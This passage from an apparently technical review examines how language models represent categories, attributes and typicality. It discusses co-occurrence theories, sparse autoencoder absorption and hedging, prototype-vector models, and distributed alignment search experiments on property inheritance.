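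*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* applies this method to categories. It assumes that M for a pair of words depends only on the number of steps between them in WordNet and falls as that number grows. In one fitted version, M is about 0.57 for a word and its immediate category, 0.17 for two members of the same category, and 0.014 for "bird" and "flower", which are four steps apart through "animal", "organism" and "plant". The paper proves that, in idealised trees where every category has exactly two subcategories, the strongest mode that separates branches splits the tree at the top and weaker modes split it lower down. In this example, the strongest separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Saxe and colleagues' network shows the same broad-to-fine order.

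The paper tested the prediction on many trees of 15 words each. The main modes matched the theory much better than they did after shuffling, both in Word2Vec-style vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. Vectors calculated from the fitted formula also reproduced the angles close to 90 degrees that Park and colleagues had found, so a model doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchy to produce them.

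The four accounts do not rest on the same kind of evidence:

| | Proved for | Shown in small models | Compared with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | Two-layer linear networks that learn given attributes | Simulations of the same networks | No |
| Prieto and colleagues | Linear autoencoders and data with few patterns | Nonlinear autoencoders trained on lists of words | Only by likeness to structures that others had found |
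| Karkada and colleagues | Word vectors when co-occurrence is symmetric | Vectors trained on Wikipedia | Months, years and US states |
| *Hierarchical Concept Geometry* | Word vectors for idealised two-way trees | Word2Vec-style vectors for WordNet categories | Output vectors of Gemma 2B |

### Typicality breaks the symmetry

The two theories of word co-occurrence get their results by treating all members of a category alike. In a perfect circle, every month is equally far from the centre. In the tree, "robin" and "penguin" are both one step below "bird", so the theory gives them the same M with "bird" and no difference in typicality. The paper's full assumption is

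P_ij = P_i P_j (C(distance) + ε_ij)

where C is the average effect of distance and ε_ij is how far a particular pair departs from it. The derivation drops ε, and that is where typicality would have to be. "Robin" would appear with "bird", or with the words that usually surround birds, more often than the average for that distance, and "penguin" less often.

Word2Vec's vectors partly matched human typicality ratings in the test by Shani and colleagues, which is some evidence that word co-occurrence contains information about typicality. A direct test would be to calculate the first mode of M for birds and the words around them, then compare the birds' weights on that mode with human ratings. M already corrects for how common each word is, but rare words have noisier counts, so the comparison should use birds whose names are about equally frequent.

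The theories fit correlated attributes better, because they predict overlap wherever words appear in the same contexts, as words for kindness and softness probably do. But a match with a language model's geometry doesn't show that co-occurrence caused it. Text reflects how the world is organised, so a model that learned categories because they help it predict words would produce much the same geometry. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would have to change the text, retrain the model and see whether the geometry changes. Karkada and colleagues did this for word vectors when they deleted the months' co-occurrence counts.

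### Which sentences teach an attribute?

Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, retrained a small language model on altered text to find out which kinds of sentence teach a model that, for example, airplanes are fast but airplanes with broken engines are not. They measured the model's answers rather than its vectors.

Their measure compares the probability of "fast" with that of the model's preferred next word:

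G = log p(fast) − log p(preferred word)

G is 0 if "fast" is the model's preferred word and negative otherwise. A model with flexible knowledge should give the highest G after "Airplanes with strong engines are". G should be lower after "Airplanes are" and similar after "Red airplanes are", because the colour is irrelevant. It should be lower still after "Airplanes with broken engines are" and lowest after "Slow airplanes are". Mun and colleagues checked four comparisons between neighbouring prompts in this order.

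They first tested existing models, ten sizes of Pythia and two of OLMo 3, on 199 category-attribute pairs. Half the pairs came from studies of people, including object norms and surveys of stereotypes, and the other half came from the models' own answers. Random guessing would be right about half the time on each comparison.

| | Share of pairs in the expected order |
|---|---|
| Helpful context above plain statement | 82% for the smallest Pythia, about 50% for the largest models |
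| Plain statement at least equal to irrelevant context | 71% for the smallest Pythia, up to 96% for larger ones |
| Irrelevant context above weakening context | 45% to 58% |
| Weakening context above contradictory context | 10% to 24% |

The last row probably exaggerates the models' errors. The contradictory sentences contain the opposite of the attribute, and "slow" may make "fast" more likely simply because the two words often appear together. The third row doesn't have this problem, and there the models hardly lower the probability of "fast" for a broken airplane.

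Mun and colleagues also looked for links with the models' public training data. The larger Pythia models did slightly better on pairs whose words co-occurred more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.14. They also did slightly better on pairs that often appeared with a context supporting the attribute, such as a sentence about cooks who keep the ovens hot. Only two of the correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests, 0.13 for co-occurrence and 0.16 for supporting contexts, and each accounts for less than 3% of the variance. How often an attribute's name appears near a category's name therefore only weakly predicts how flexibly a model will use the attribute.

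For the controlled test, they invented two categories, "valins", which are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. They mixed sentences about them into simple children's stories and trained a model with 68 million parameters from scratch on each version:

- Plain repetition ("The pezzdens are fast") taught the default well. The model kept it in irrelevant contexts 90% of the time, but a helpful context raised the probability above the plain statement in only 3% of comparisons.
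- Sentences in which the attribute depended on context raised the figure for helpful contexts to 62%, while the default held in irrelevant contexts only 35% of the time.
- Sentences about exceptions, with no reason given, nearly erased the default, which held only 17% of the time.

A mixture of all the types scored highest overall, at 0.51, compared with about 0.47 for repetition and 0.41 for exceptions. These gaps are small, and 0.51 is roughly chance, although the model trained on the mixture was far above chance on some comparisons and far below it on others. The published intervals cover variation between saved versions of a model during training, not between separately trained models, and the study used only two invented categories.

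The larger contrasts, such as 90% against 17%, are harder to dismiss. In Saxe and colleagues' theory, only the entries in the table matter, so the phrasing of ten statements that birds fly and one that penguins don't would make no difference. A model that learns from text also seems to be affected by whether a sentence gives a reason for the exception.

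## Can sparse autoencoders and learned prototype vectors isolate categories and attributes?

A probe can only find attributes that a researcher has already chosen and labelled. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can look for directions without labels, by reconstructing a model's hidden states from a few of the SAE's latents. If each latent represented one attribute, researchers could check whether a model represents a penguin as a bird, a swimmer or a flier. But in RAVEL, swapping SAE latents between cities separated the cities' attributes no better than leaving the model unchanged would have. Correlated attributes may be part of the reason, because they can distort what the latents represent.

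### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a list of activations z, one per latent, and the decoder turns the activations back into an approximation ĥ of the hidden state:

z = ReLU(W_enc (h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

W_enc determines which hidden states activate each latent, and W_dec contains the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. The vectors b and c are constants, and the ReLU makes each latent either inactive or active with some positive strength. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

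|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so a larger λ usually leaves fewer latents active. Some SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k strongest latents.

Models store more properties than their hidden states have dimensions, so SAEs usually have many more latents than the hidden state has dimensions. For example, Bolik and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 3 270M, whose hidden states have 640 dimensions. In the least sparse of these SAEs, roughly 60 to 150 latents are active at a time.

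There is reason to expect an SAE to learn one latent per attribute, even though its training objective isn't defined in terms of attributes. Twenty yes/no attributes can combine in more than a million ways, and an SAE can reconstruct every combination with just 20 latents if each represents one attribute, rather than using a separate latent for each combination. This argument is strongest when attributes occur independently. When they are correlated, a few combinations cover most cases, so latents for combinations become more useful.

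### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tests how correlation between attributes affects an SAE, using artificial hidden states built from four attributes, A, B, C and D. Each attribute had its own direction in a 50-dimensional space, at right angles to the others. A occurred in 25% of the examples, and B, C and D in 5% each. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million examples. When the attributes occurred independently, the SAE learned exactly one latent for each.

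They then let B occur only together with A, much as "robin" implies "bird", and kept its frequency at 5%. The latents for C and D stayed the same, but the other two changed:

| Attributes present | Latent for A | Latent for B |
|---|---|---|
| A only | Active | Inactive |
| A and B | Inactive | Active |

The latent for B now added the directions of both A and B to the reconstruction, so the latent for A was no longer needed when B was present, an effect Chanin and colleagues call *absorption*.

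The penalty on activity explains why it happens. Let δ be the amount of A's direction that the latent for B has absorbed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). When both attributes are present, the latent for A has an activation of 1 − δ and the latent for B has an activation of 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ) v(A) + [v(B) + δ v(A)] = v(A) + v(B)

which is correct whatever δ is. But with A alone in 20% of the examples and both attributes in 5%, the average activity is

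0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ) = 0.30 − 0.05 δ

The average activity is lowest, at 0.25, when δ is 1. Many SAEs also require each latent's direction to have length 1. The combined direction of A and B then needs an activation of 1.41 instead of 1, which raises the average activity to 0.27, still below 0.30. So absorption lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. An SAE at layer 3 had a latent that activated on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short", which had its own latent. The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for tokens starting with S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When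 the researchers first removed the S direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds trained by others. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in sparser ones. They measured it on spelling, which they chose because the correct answer is known for every token, so the rates may not apply to categories of animals or tools.

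Suppose an SAE has a latent for "bird" and another for "robin", but none for "dunnock", a less familiar bird. If the robin latent absorbs the bird direction, the bird latent will be inactive for robins and active for dunnocks. Someone who measured typicality by how strongly the bird latent activates would conclude that dunnocks are more typical birds than robins.

"Bird" and "flies" are a looser pair, since penguins don't fly and bats do. A variant of the toy experiment is closer to this case. In it, B occurred with A 95% of the time and without A 5% of the time. If we read B as "bird" and A as "flies", the published activations become:

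| | Bird | Flies | "Bird" latent | "Flies" latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Penguin | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

The animals illustrate two possible mistakes. The robin seems to fly less than the bat, although their hidden states contain the same amount of flight. The robin also seems slightly more of a bird than the penguin, because the bird latent has absorbed some of the flight direction. That order matches human typicality ratings, but these artificial hidden states contain only two attributes, each present or absent, and no typicality.

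### Hedging

Absorption occurs when an SAE has a latent for each attribute, and a different problem arises when it has too few. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the simplest case, an SAE with one latent and two attributes. The main attribute occurred in 25% of the examples. The other occurred in 20% of those examples and in no others.

The latent mixed the two attributes instead of representing only the main one. Its direction's cosine with the less frequent attribute was about a quarter of its cosine with the main one. The researchers call this mixing *hedging*.

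Hedging comes from the reconstruction error. Suppose that the latent has an activation of 1 whenever the main attribute is present. If it adds only the direction of the main attribute, v₁, the squared error is 0 in 80% of these cases and 1 in the other 20%, so the average is 0.20. If it adds v₁ + 0.2 v₂, the average error is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

The latent therefore does better by always adding a little of the less frequent attribute, although this is never exactly right. If the encoder and decoder share a direction and there are no constant terms, the best proportion is about 0.24, which matches the ratio the researchers found.

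The vector v₁ + 0.2 v₂ is also the average of all examples that have the main attribute, so a hedging latent can resemble a category's centroid simply because averages reduce squared error.

For "bird" and "flies", a share of 90% is more realistic than 20%. If we also assume for simplicity that only birds fly, the same calculation gives a single latent with a cosine of 0.73 with "bird" and 0.69 with "flies". A robin activates it at 1.41 and a penguin at 0.73, so the robin seems almost twice as much of a bird, although the bird direction is equally strong in both. As in the earlier bird probe example, the order of the animals could match typicality ratings even if the model doesn't represent typicality itself.

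Hedging can occur even when neither attribute implies the other. Chanin and colleagues also let the less frequent attribute occur in 10% of the examples without the main one. The latent still mixed the two when the penalty on activity was low, but not when it was a hundred times higher. When the attributes occurred together less often than chance predicts, the latent included a negative amount of the other attribute, and raising the penalty did not help. A latent for flying might therefore be less active for a duck, because most animals that swim don't fly. In these weakly correlated cases, an SAE with enough latents for both attributes separated them correctly.

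The two problems call for opposite remedies:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Penalty on activity | Reconstruction error when there are too few latents |
| Worse in | SAEs with many latents | SAEs with few latents |
| Possible effect on a "bird" latent | Weak or inactive for some birds | Responds partly to flight |

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had included part of an attribute that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should change along the new one's. They compared this change with the change along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained even with 65,536. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed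 most along the new direction represented a piece of HTML code used mainly for such links.

*Matryoshka* SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the hidden state on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. If a small group has a general "bird" latent but no robin latent to replace it, the bird latent can't easily be inactive for robins. But the small groups are SAEs with few latents, so they hedge more. Giving them less weight in training reduced both absorption and hedging in a toy model and improved several scores on Gemma 2 2B. However, a single weighting can't always balance the two problems for every attribute.

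### Comparing words by their active latents

Even if single latents are imperfect, a word's whole set of active latents might describe it well. Bolik and colleagues tested this with the same typicality benchmark that Shani and colleagues had used. They took the hidden states of each word in the sentence "This is a {word}." and recorded which latents were active for any of its tokens. They then measured the similarity of two words by the overlap of these sets:

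similarity = latents active for both words / latents active for at least one

If "robin" has 80 active latents, "bird" has 70, and they share 30, their similarity is 30/120, or 0.25.

The next table shows how well clusters based on these similarities matched human categories, measured by adjusted mutual information (AMI) as before. Each score comes from the model's best layer, and the last column gives the range across that model's SAEs.

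| | Cosine between hidden states | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.379 to 0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.391 to 0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.367 to 0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.357 to 0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.271 to 0.444 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.304 | 0.217 to 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.295 to 0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

SAE latents did better than the hidden states in only four of the 35 combinations of model and SAE type that the study compared. All four used the least sparse type of SAE on the larger Gemma models. Some of the low scores for Gemma come from SAEs that were available for only a few layers, so the best layer may have been missing.

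To study typicality, Bolik and colleagues ranked a category's members by the overlap between each member and the category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". In most categories, the correlations with human ratings were scattered around zero, whatever the model, layer or SAE. The overlaps agreed much better with the cosines between hidden states at the same layer. Those cosines also match human typicality poorly, so the overlaps' poor match is not surprising.

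A word with several tokens collects latents from all of them, which can lower its similarity score for reasons unrelated to meaning. If a two-token bird name has 150 active latents and shares 30 with "bird", its similarity is 30/190, or 0.16, compared with 0.25 for "robin" in the example above.

More importantly, the measure records only which latents are active, not how strongly. If a bird latent has an activation of 1.05 for a robin and 0.95 for a penguin, it counts as active for both, and the difference is lost. The near-zero correlations therefore show that overlap between sets of active latents doesn't capture typicality. The activation strengths may still reflect it, since they seemed to contain useful information for the abstract nouns that Chlapanis and colleagues studied. A better test would fit a model to predict typicality from the strengths, then evaluate it on categories left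 out of the fit.

### Shovels and yellow shovels

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if active latents worked like a list of attributes, the word "shovel" should still activate all its usual latents when it follows "yellow", and perhaps some for the colour. SAEs trained on artificial hidden states came close to this. When Bolik and colleagues combined two attributes, the active latents largely matched those for the two attributes separately, with an overlap typically between 0.8 and 1, as long as the SAE had enough latents.

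They then tested real models with 200 nouns, giving each up to five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. Looking only at the noun's own tokens, they found that adding adjectives typically made 20% to 60% of its original latents inactive. The share was larger in later layers, where a single adjective often made about half of them inactive. It also grew with the number of adjectives, though the first usually had the largest effect.

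Part of the loss may come from counting latents only as active or inactive. Bolik and colleagues examined the values that the encoder computes before it sets inactive latents to zero. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer had values close to zero at the noun, so the adjective had removed their signal without making them strongly negative. In Mistral 7B, almost all such latents had clearly negative values. The SAEs for GPT-2 small keep a fixed number of latents active, so one can become active only if another becomes inactive.

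Absorption could also contribute, if "yellow shovel" activates a more specific latent that replaces a general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because Gemma's matryoshka SAEs, designed to reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same way as the other types. But the other types belonged to different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SAE design. The researchers also added random combinations of latent directions to the hidden states to test whether overlapping directions could cause the losses. In the Gemma models, this mostly affected early and middle layers, whereas real adjectives caused larger losses in later ones.

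Some of the losses may not be errors. A latent that represents a noun directly after an article should be active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel", which would help explain why the first adjective matters most. Replacing "yellow" with a word that adds almost no meaning, such as "certain", would show how many latents change just because another word comes before the noun.

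### Models built around learned prototype vectors

Instead of searching for categories in a finished model, researchers can build a model around vectors that they call prototypes. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, did this in a design called PRISM. It approximates the final hidden state with a few learned prototype vectors:

h = Σ a_i p_i + r

Here p_i is a learned prototype vector and r is whatever the vectors don't explain. The weight a_i is the cosine between h and p_i, or zero if the cosine is negative or p_i is not among the vectors most similar to h. In the main small-scale experiments, PRISM had 1,024 vectors and used at most 16 for each prediction. Because the model's output is a linear function of h, researchers can calculate how much each vector adds to the score of every possible next word.

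This resembles an SAE, but PRISM's vectors are part of the model and trained with it. Two extra training terms pull each vector towards the most similar hidden state in the current batch, and each hidden state towards its most similar vector. Ley and colleagues therefore treat the vectors as centres of clusters of similar contexts. For example, when a children's story says something broken can be fixed "with a little", one vector supports "love", "care" and "creativity", while another supports "help", "work" and "fix".

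They also tested whether an ordinary model already has this structure. They took a model trained normally on simple children's stories, replaced its output stage with PRISM's, and trained the new parts. In the table, coverage measures how close the learned prototype vectors come to real hidden states, and the share is the fraction of the support for the correct next word that comes through those vectors. Lower prediction error is better.

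| | Coverage | Share of support | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to an ordinary model | 0.27 to 0.47 | 0.60 to 0.72 | 1.227 to 1.249 |
| PRISM trained from the start | 0.987 | 0.941 | 1.251 |

The fitted vectors were useful for prediction, but most were not close to real hidden states. Ley and colleagues conclude that the cleanest prototype structure appears only when the whole model is trained with it. The clustering terms matter too, because a model trained from the start without them had a coverage of only 0.179. That model still predicted about as well, so a model can predict these stories well without this kind of structure.

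However, low coverage doesn't prove that the ordinary model's hidden states have no clusters, because the scores show how well one method balanced several goals. A vector could lie very close to any one hidden state by copying it, but the vectors also had to reconstruct many other hidden states and help predict words.

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses "prototype" in a different sense. Its design replaces self-attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens into a token's hidden state. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has a learned prototype vector that filters what passes through it. A token sends more information to channels whose vectors resemble its hidden state, and later tokens retrieve information from the channels in a similar way.

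Some of these vectors correspond to recognisable concepts. Disrupting one that responded to text about women lowered the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6%, and by about 3% on average. Disrupting another that partly represented men could raise that probability by about 17%. But when Yordanov and colleagues had GPT-5.1 examine the text that most strongly activated each vector, it found an average of almost four unrelated themes per vector, slightly fewer than the 4.3 to 4.7 for SAE latents from a comparable ordinary model. The researchers caution that the vectors' labels are approximations.

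A prototype in Rosch's sense summarizes the usual attributes of a category's members, and neither kind of vector does this. PRISM's vectors group contexts by what helps to predict the next word. "Robin" and "penguin" could activate different vectors because "sang" often follows one and "swam" the other, while "robin" and "child" could share a vector because "sang" follows both. The Prototype Transformer's vectors control how information moves between tokens, and nothing in their training makes them an average of a category's members.

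Neither study compared its vectors with typicality ratings. Researchers could find a vector that is active for many birds and check whether it is more active for the birds that people rate as more typical. They would need birds with equally common names, and several sentences per bird because PRISM's vectors depend on the next word as well as the bird.

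## Does the model use graded category structure in its inferences?

Even if a probe can rank birds by typicality from a model's hidden states, the model may never use that ranking. Only some directions in a hidden state affect what later layers compute. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 3 for "robin" and 1 for "penguin", and the second is 2 for both. If the later layers use only the second entry, a probe on the first can separate the two birds perfectly, but changing the first entry has no effect on the model's output.

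Real models show a milder version of this. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared ways of finding a direction for a chosen concept, such as the gender of a pronoun, across 15 tasks and ten models. Directions built from hidden states were best for detecting the concept, while those built from gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would affect its output, were best for changing what the model did.

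To find out whether a model uses typicality, researchers need an inference that typicality should affect and a way to change the model's internal representation of typicality.

### If birds are daxable, are penguins?

One such inference is *property inheritance*, in which members of a category take on its properties. If dogs have a certain hormone, corgis should have it too. In a strict hierarchy every member inherits equally, but *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree* (Sloman, 1998) reports five experiments in which people did not apply this rule consistently. They extended a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. Sloman suggested that people may judge how similar the two categories are instead of consulting a stored hierarchy.

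Familiar facts are a poor way to test this. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012), in *Semantic Memory Redux*, point out that experiments with sentences such as "Canaries breathe" gave contradictory results, because familiarity and word associations also affect people's responses. They taught people new material instead. For language models, an invented property serves the same purpose. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, told models that a category, such as birds, is "daxable" and asked whether something else, such as robins, is daxable too. (The earlier "dax" test by Misra and colleagues went the other way, from robins to all birds.)

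They took 2,016 pairs of a category and a member from a database of everyday objects, covering 44 categories. For every category they added an equal number of non-members, half of them the most similar to the category and half the least similar. This made 4,032 pairs. They built the set twice, with two measures of similarity:

- The human-based measure uses vectors of 49 numbers, fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. A category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, so similarity to "bird" means closeness to the centroid of the birds.
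- The word-sense measure uses vectors from a language model, with a separate vector for each meaning of a word. The bat that flies and the bat used in sport therefore have different vectors.

Neither is a typicality rating. On the human-based measure a penguin has a similarity of 0.82 to "bird", but a bee has 0.92.

A model's answer was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The table gives four examples from Gemma 2 9B, along with similarity values based on human data.

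| Told that garden tools are daxable, are these? | Member | Similarity | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovels | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hoses | Yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Spears | No | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ham | No | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The model answers yes for the hose, but less confidently than for the shovel, and it wrongly answers yes for the spear. Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often each model gave more probability to yes for members and to no for non-members, which they call taxonomic sensitivity. Guessing would give a sensitivity of 0.50. They also calculated the rank correlation between the probability of yes and similarity.

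| | Sensitivity, human-based set | Sensitivity, word-sense set | Correlation with human-based similarity | Correlation with word-sense similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

When the question was about a different invented property from the one in the premise, the models preferred "no" in 83% to 98% of cases, so they were not just answering "yes" to anything plausible. The sensitivities may be slightly inflated, though, because the researchers chose each model's prompt format based on how well the model did on this measure.

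The correlations are harder to interpret, because members are usually more similar to their category than non-members are. Judging from the sizes of the paper's test sets, about 67% of members and 33% of non-members fall in the more similar half of their category's pairs on the human-based measure. A model that answered purely by membership would therefore still show a correlation of about 0.34 between its answers and this high/low split. The separate averages for members and non-members are better evidence, and in both groups the models gave a higher average probability of "yes" to the more similar items.

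So the models' answers are graded, much as people's are. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because "birds are daxable" may be like "birds fly", which is true even though penguins don't fly.

### Moving a judgement from one question to another

Rodriguez and colleagues then used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), the technique behind the most successful methods in RAVEL, to look for the part of the hidden state that produces these answers. DAS starts from a hypothesis about the steps a model goes through. Their hypothesis was that the model works out whether B is a kind of A, and answers yes if it is and the two properties match.

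If some part of the hidden state stores that judgement, copying that part from one question to another should copy the judgement too. For example, the base question might be about birds and orchids, where the answer should be no, and the source question about birds and robins, where it should be yes. Copying that part from the source to the base should make the model answer yes about orchids.

The relevant part probably doesn't coincide with particular entries of the hidden state, so DAS learns a *rotation*, a change of axes that keeps all lengths and angles the same. In the new axes, some of the coordinates make up the *subspace* to be copied. The researcher replaces those coordinates with the source's, keeps the rest, and rotates back. This gives

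h′ = h_base + P Pᵀ (h_source − h_base)

where the columns of P are the directions that span the subspace. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the model, until the outputs after copying agree with the hypothesis as often as possible. The version used here also learns how large the subspace should be. The score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of new base and source questions for which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%.

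The search worked best at the last token of the second noun ("robins"), around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. It worked poorly at the first noun, as expected, because the model has not yet processed the second noun there. As a control, the researchers trained the search to produce the words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". Accuracy was always lower with these words, so the search can't impose arbitrary mappings.

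### Are taxonomy and similarity entangled?

A subspace that carries the judgement might encode membership, similarity or both. To find out, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the search for the subspace only on pairs where membership and similarity agree, such as shovels (a similar member) and ham (a dissimilar non-member). They then tested it on pairs where membership and similarity conflict, such as hoses and spears. Accuracy fell substantially in all four models, so the learned subspace relied partly on similarity.

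That could be the fault of the training pairs, which never required the search to separate the two. The researchers therefore took subspaces trained on all kinds of pairs, where only membership predicts the right answer, and tested those on the conflicting pairs too. These are the accuracies at the best location:

| | Human-based, all pairs | Human-based, conflicting pairs | Word-sense, all pairs | Word-sense, conflicting pairs |
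|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are fundamentally entangled in the models. The drop is large for human-based similarity but only 0.03 to 0.05 for the word-sense measure, so the conclusion depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

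The score also compares the model with an ideal it doesn't meet. For example, Gemma 2 9B leans towards yes on the question about garden tools and spears. If that is the source question, a subspace that copies the model's judgement will produce a yes, but the hypothesis predicts a no, so the copy counts as a failure. In line with this, accuracy on all pairs is within 0.04 of the model's own taxonomic sensitivity in every case. Some of the drop on conflicting pairs may only reflect the models' higher error rate on those pairs.

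Entanglement could also mean either that the model stores membership and similarity along directions that can't be separated, or that it stores them separately and combines them into a single signal favouring yes or no, which the search then finds. To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could search for a subspace that changes membership while preserving similarity, as RAVEL's best method did for the attributes of cities.

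Another test suggests that the model uses more than similarity. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but category membership is not, since robins are birds and birds are not robins. The researchers took copies that had turned a no into a yes and repeated them with the two nouns swapped. In Gemma 2 9B, copying at the last token of the second noun still produced a yes in only 7% to 8% of cases, so that subspace apparently distinguishes a category from its members, though the copy may just fail when the nouns appear in unfamiliar positions. In Gemma 2 2B the figure was 71% to 77%, but a different prompt lowered it to between 22% and 27%.

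For typicality, the main gap is that accuracy measures only whether the model answers yes or no. The answer should be yes for both a robin and a penguin, so copying the model's judgement about the robin to the penguin would count as correct whether the probability of yes rose or stayed the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether changing similarity inside the model changes how confidently it extends a property.

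### Can the search create the effect it finds?

DAS looks for directions that change the output, so it might find some that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen. In a version of its argument with two entries per state, the first entry differs between the two questions, but later layers don't use it. The second affects the output but is the same for both questions.

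| | State | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Base question | (0, 0) | – |
| Source question | (4, 0) | – |
| Copy the whole state | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Copy only along (1, 1)/√2 | (2, 2) | +2 |
| Copy only along (1, −1)/√2 | (2, −2) | −2 |

Copying along the diagonal direction sets the second entry to 2, a value it has in neither question. The output changes as if the direction represented the judgement, but the model never used this entry to distinguish the questions. Makelov and colleagues call the second entry *dormant*.

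They found a real case in a task where a model must work out which of two people receives something. DAS found a direction in one component that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the component contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere that passed further checks. They argue that the hidden states between layers are less prone to the problem than the inner parts of a layer.

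In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Atticus Geiger also co-authored the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

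The last two rows of the table can be interpreted in two ways. The effects of +2 and −2 add up to zero, which is the effect of copying the whole state. Either the model has two working directions that cancel, or it has none and the intervention created both. Makelov and colleagues find the first interpretation implausible because such pairs should exist in almost every layer between two components that pass information to each other.

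Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, generalise the arithmetic by proving that, for small changes, the effects of copying parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of copying the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In their example of Qwen2.5-0.5B judging movie reviews, copying along the direction that DAS learned at the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When the researchers trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared.

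They recommend comparing every learned direction with a copy of the whole state at the same place, but Rodriguez and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their control with "chart" and "view" doesn't replace it, because a dormant direction could favour "yes" without favouring "chart". The accuracy score also wouldn't show how far a direction overshot, because it counts only which answer is more likely.

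### Training a model on an invented hierarchy

Researchers can avoid the search by changing what a model learns. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight creatures with nonsense names and arranged them in a tree with three levels of branching. Creatures on the same branch shared properties, which were also nonsense words. The researchers added sentences about the creatures to the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models, without naming the categories.

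The models also learned that one creature "chubbles bragely", but their training text never attributed this property to its nearest relative. They still gave the property a higher probability for the relative than they gave to properties known only from creatures on other branches. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text. In this case, shared properties caused the models to extend new properties to other members of the same category.

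The hidden states also reflected the tree. Clustering them recovered the tree perfectly in OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly in Pythia 160M, which fits the theory of Saxe and colleagues. But Sobotka and colleagues changed only the text, not the hidden states, so their results don't show whether the models used this geometry to extend the properties or whether the geometry and the extension both came from the same training. The results also don't bear on typicality, because every creature in the tree has its branch's properties to the same extent.

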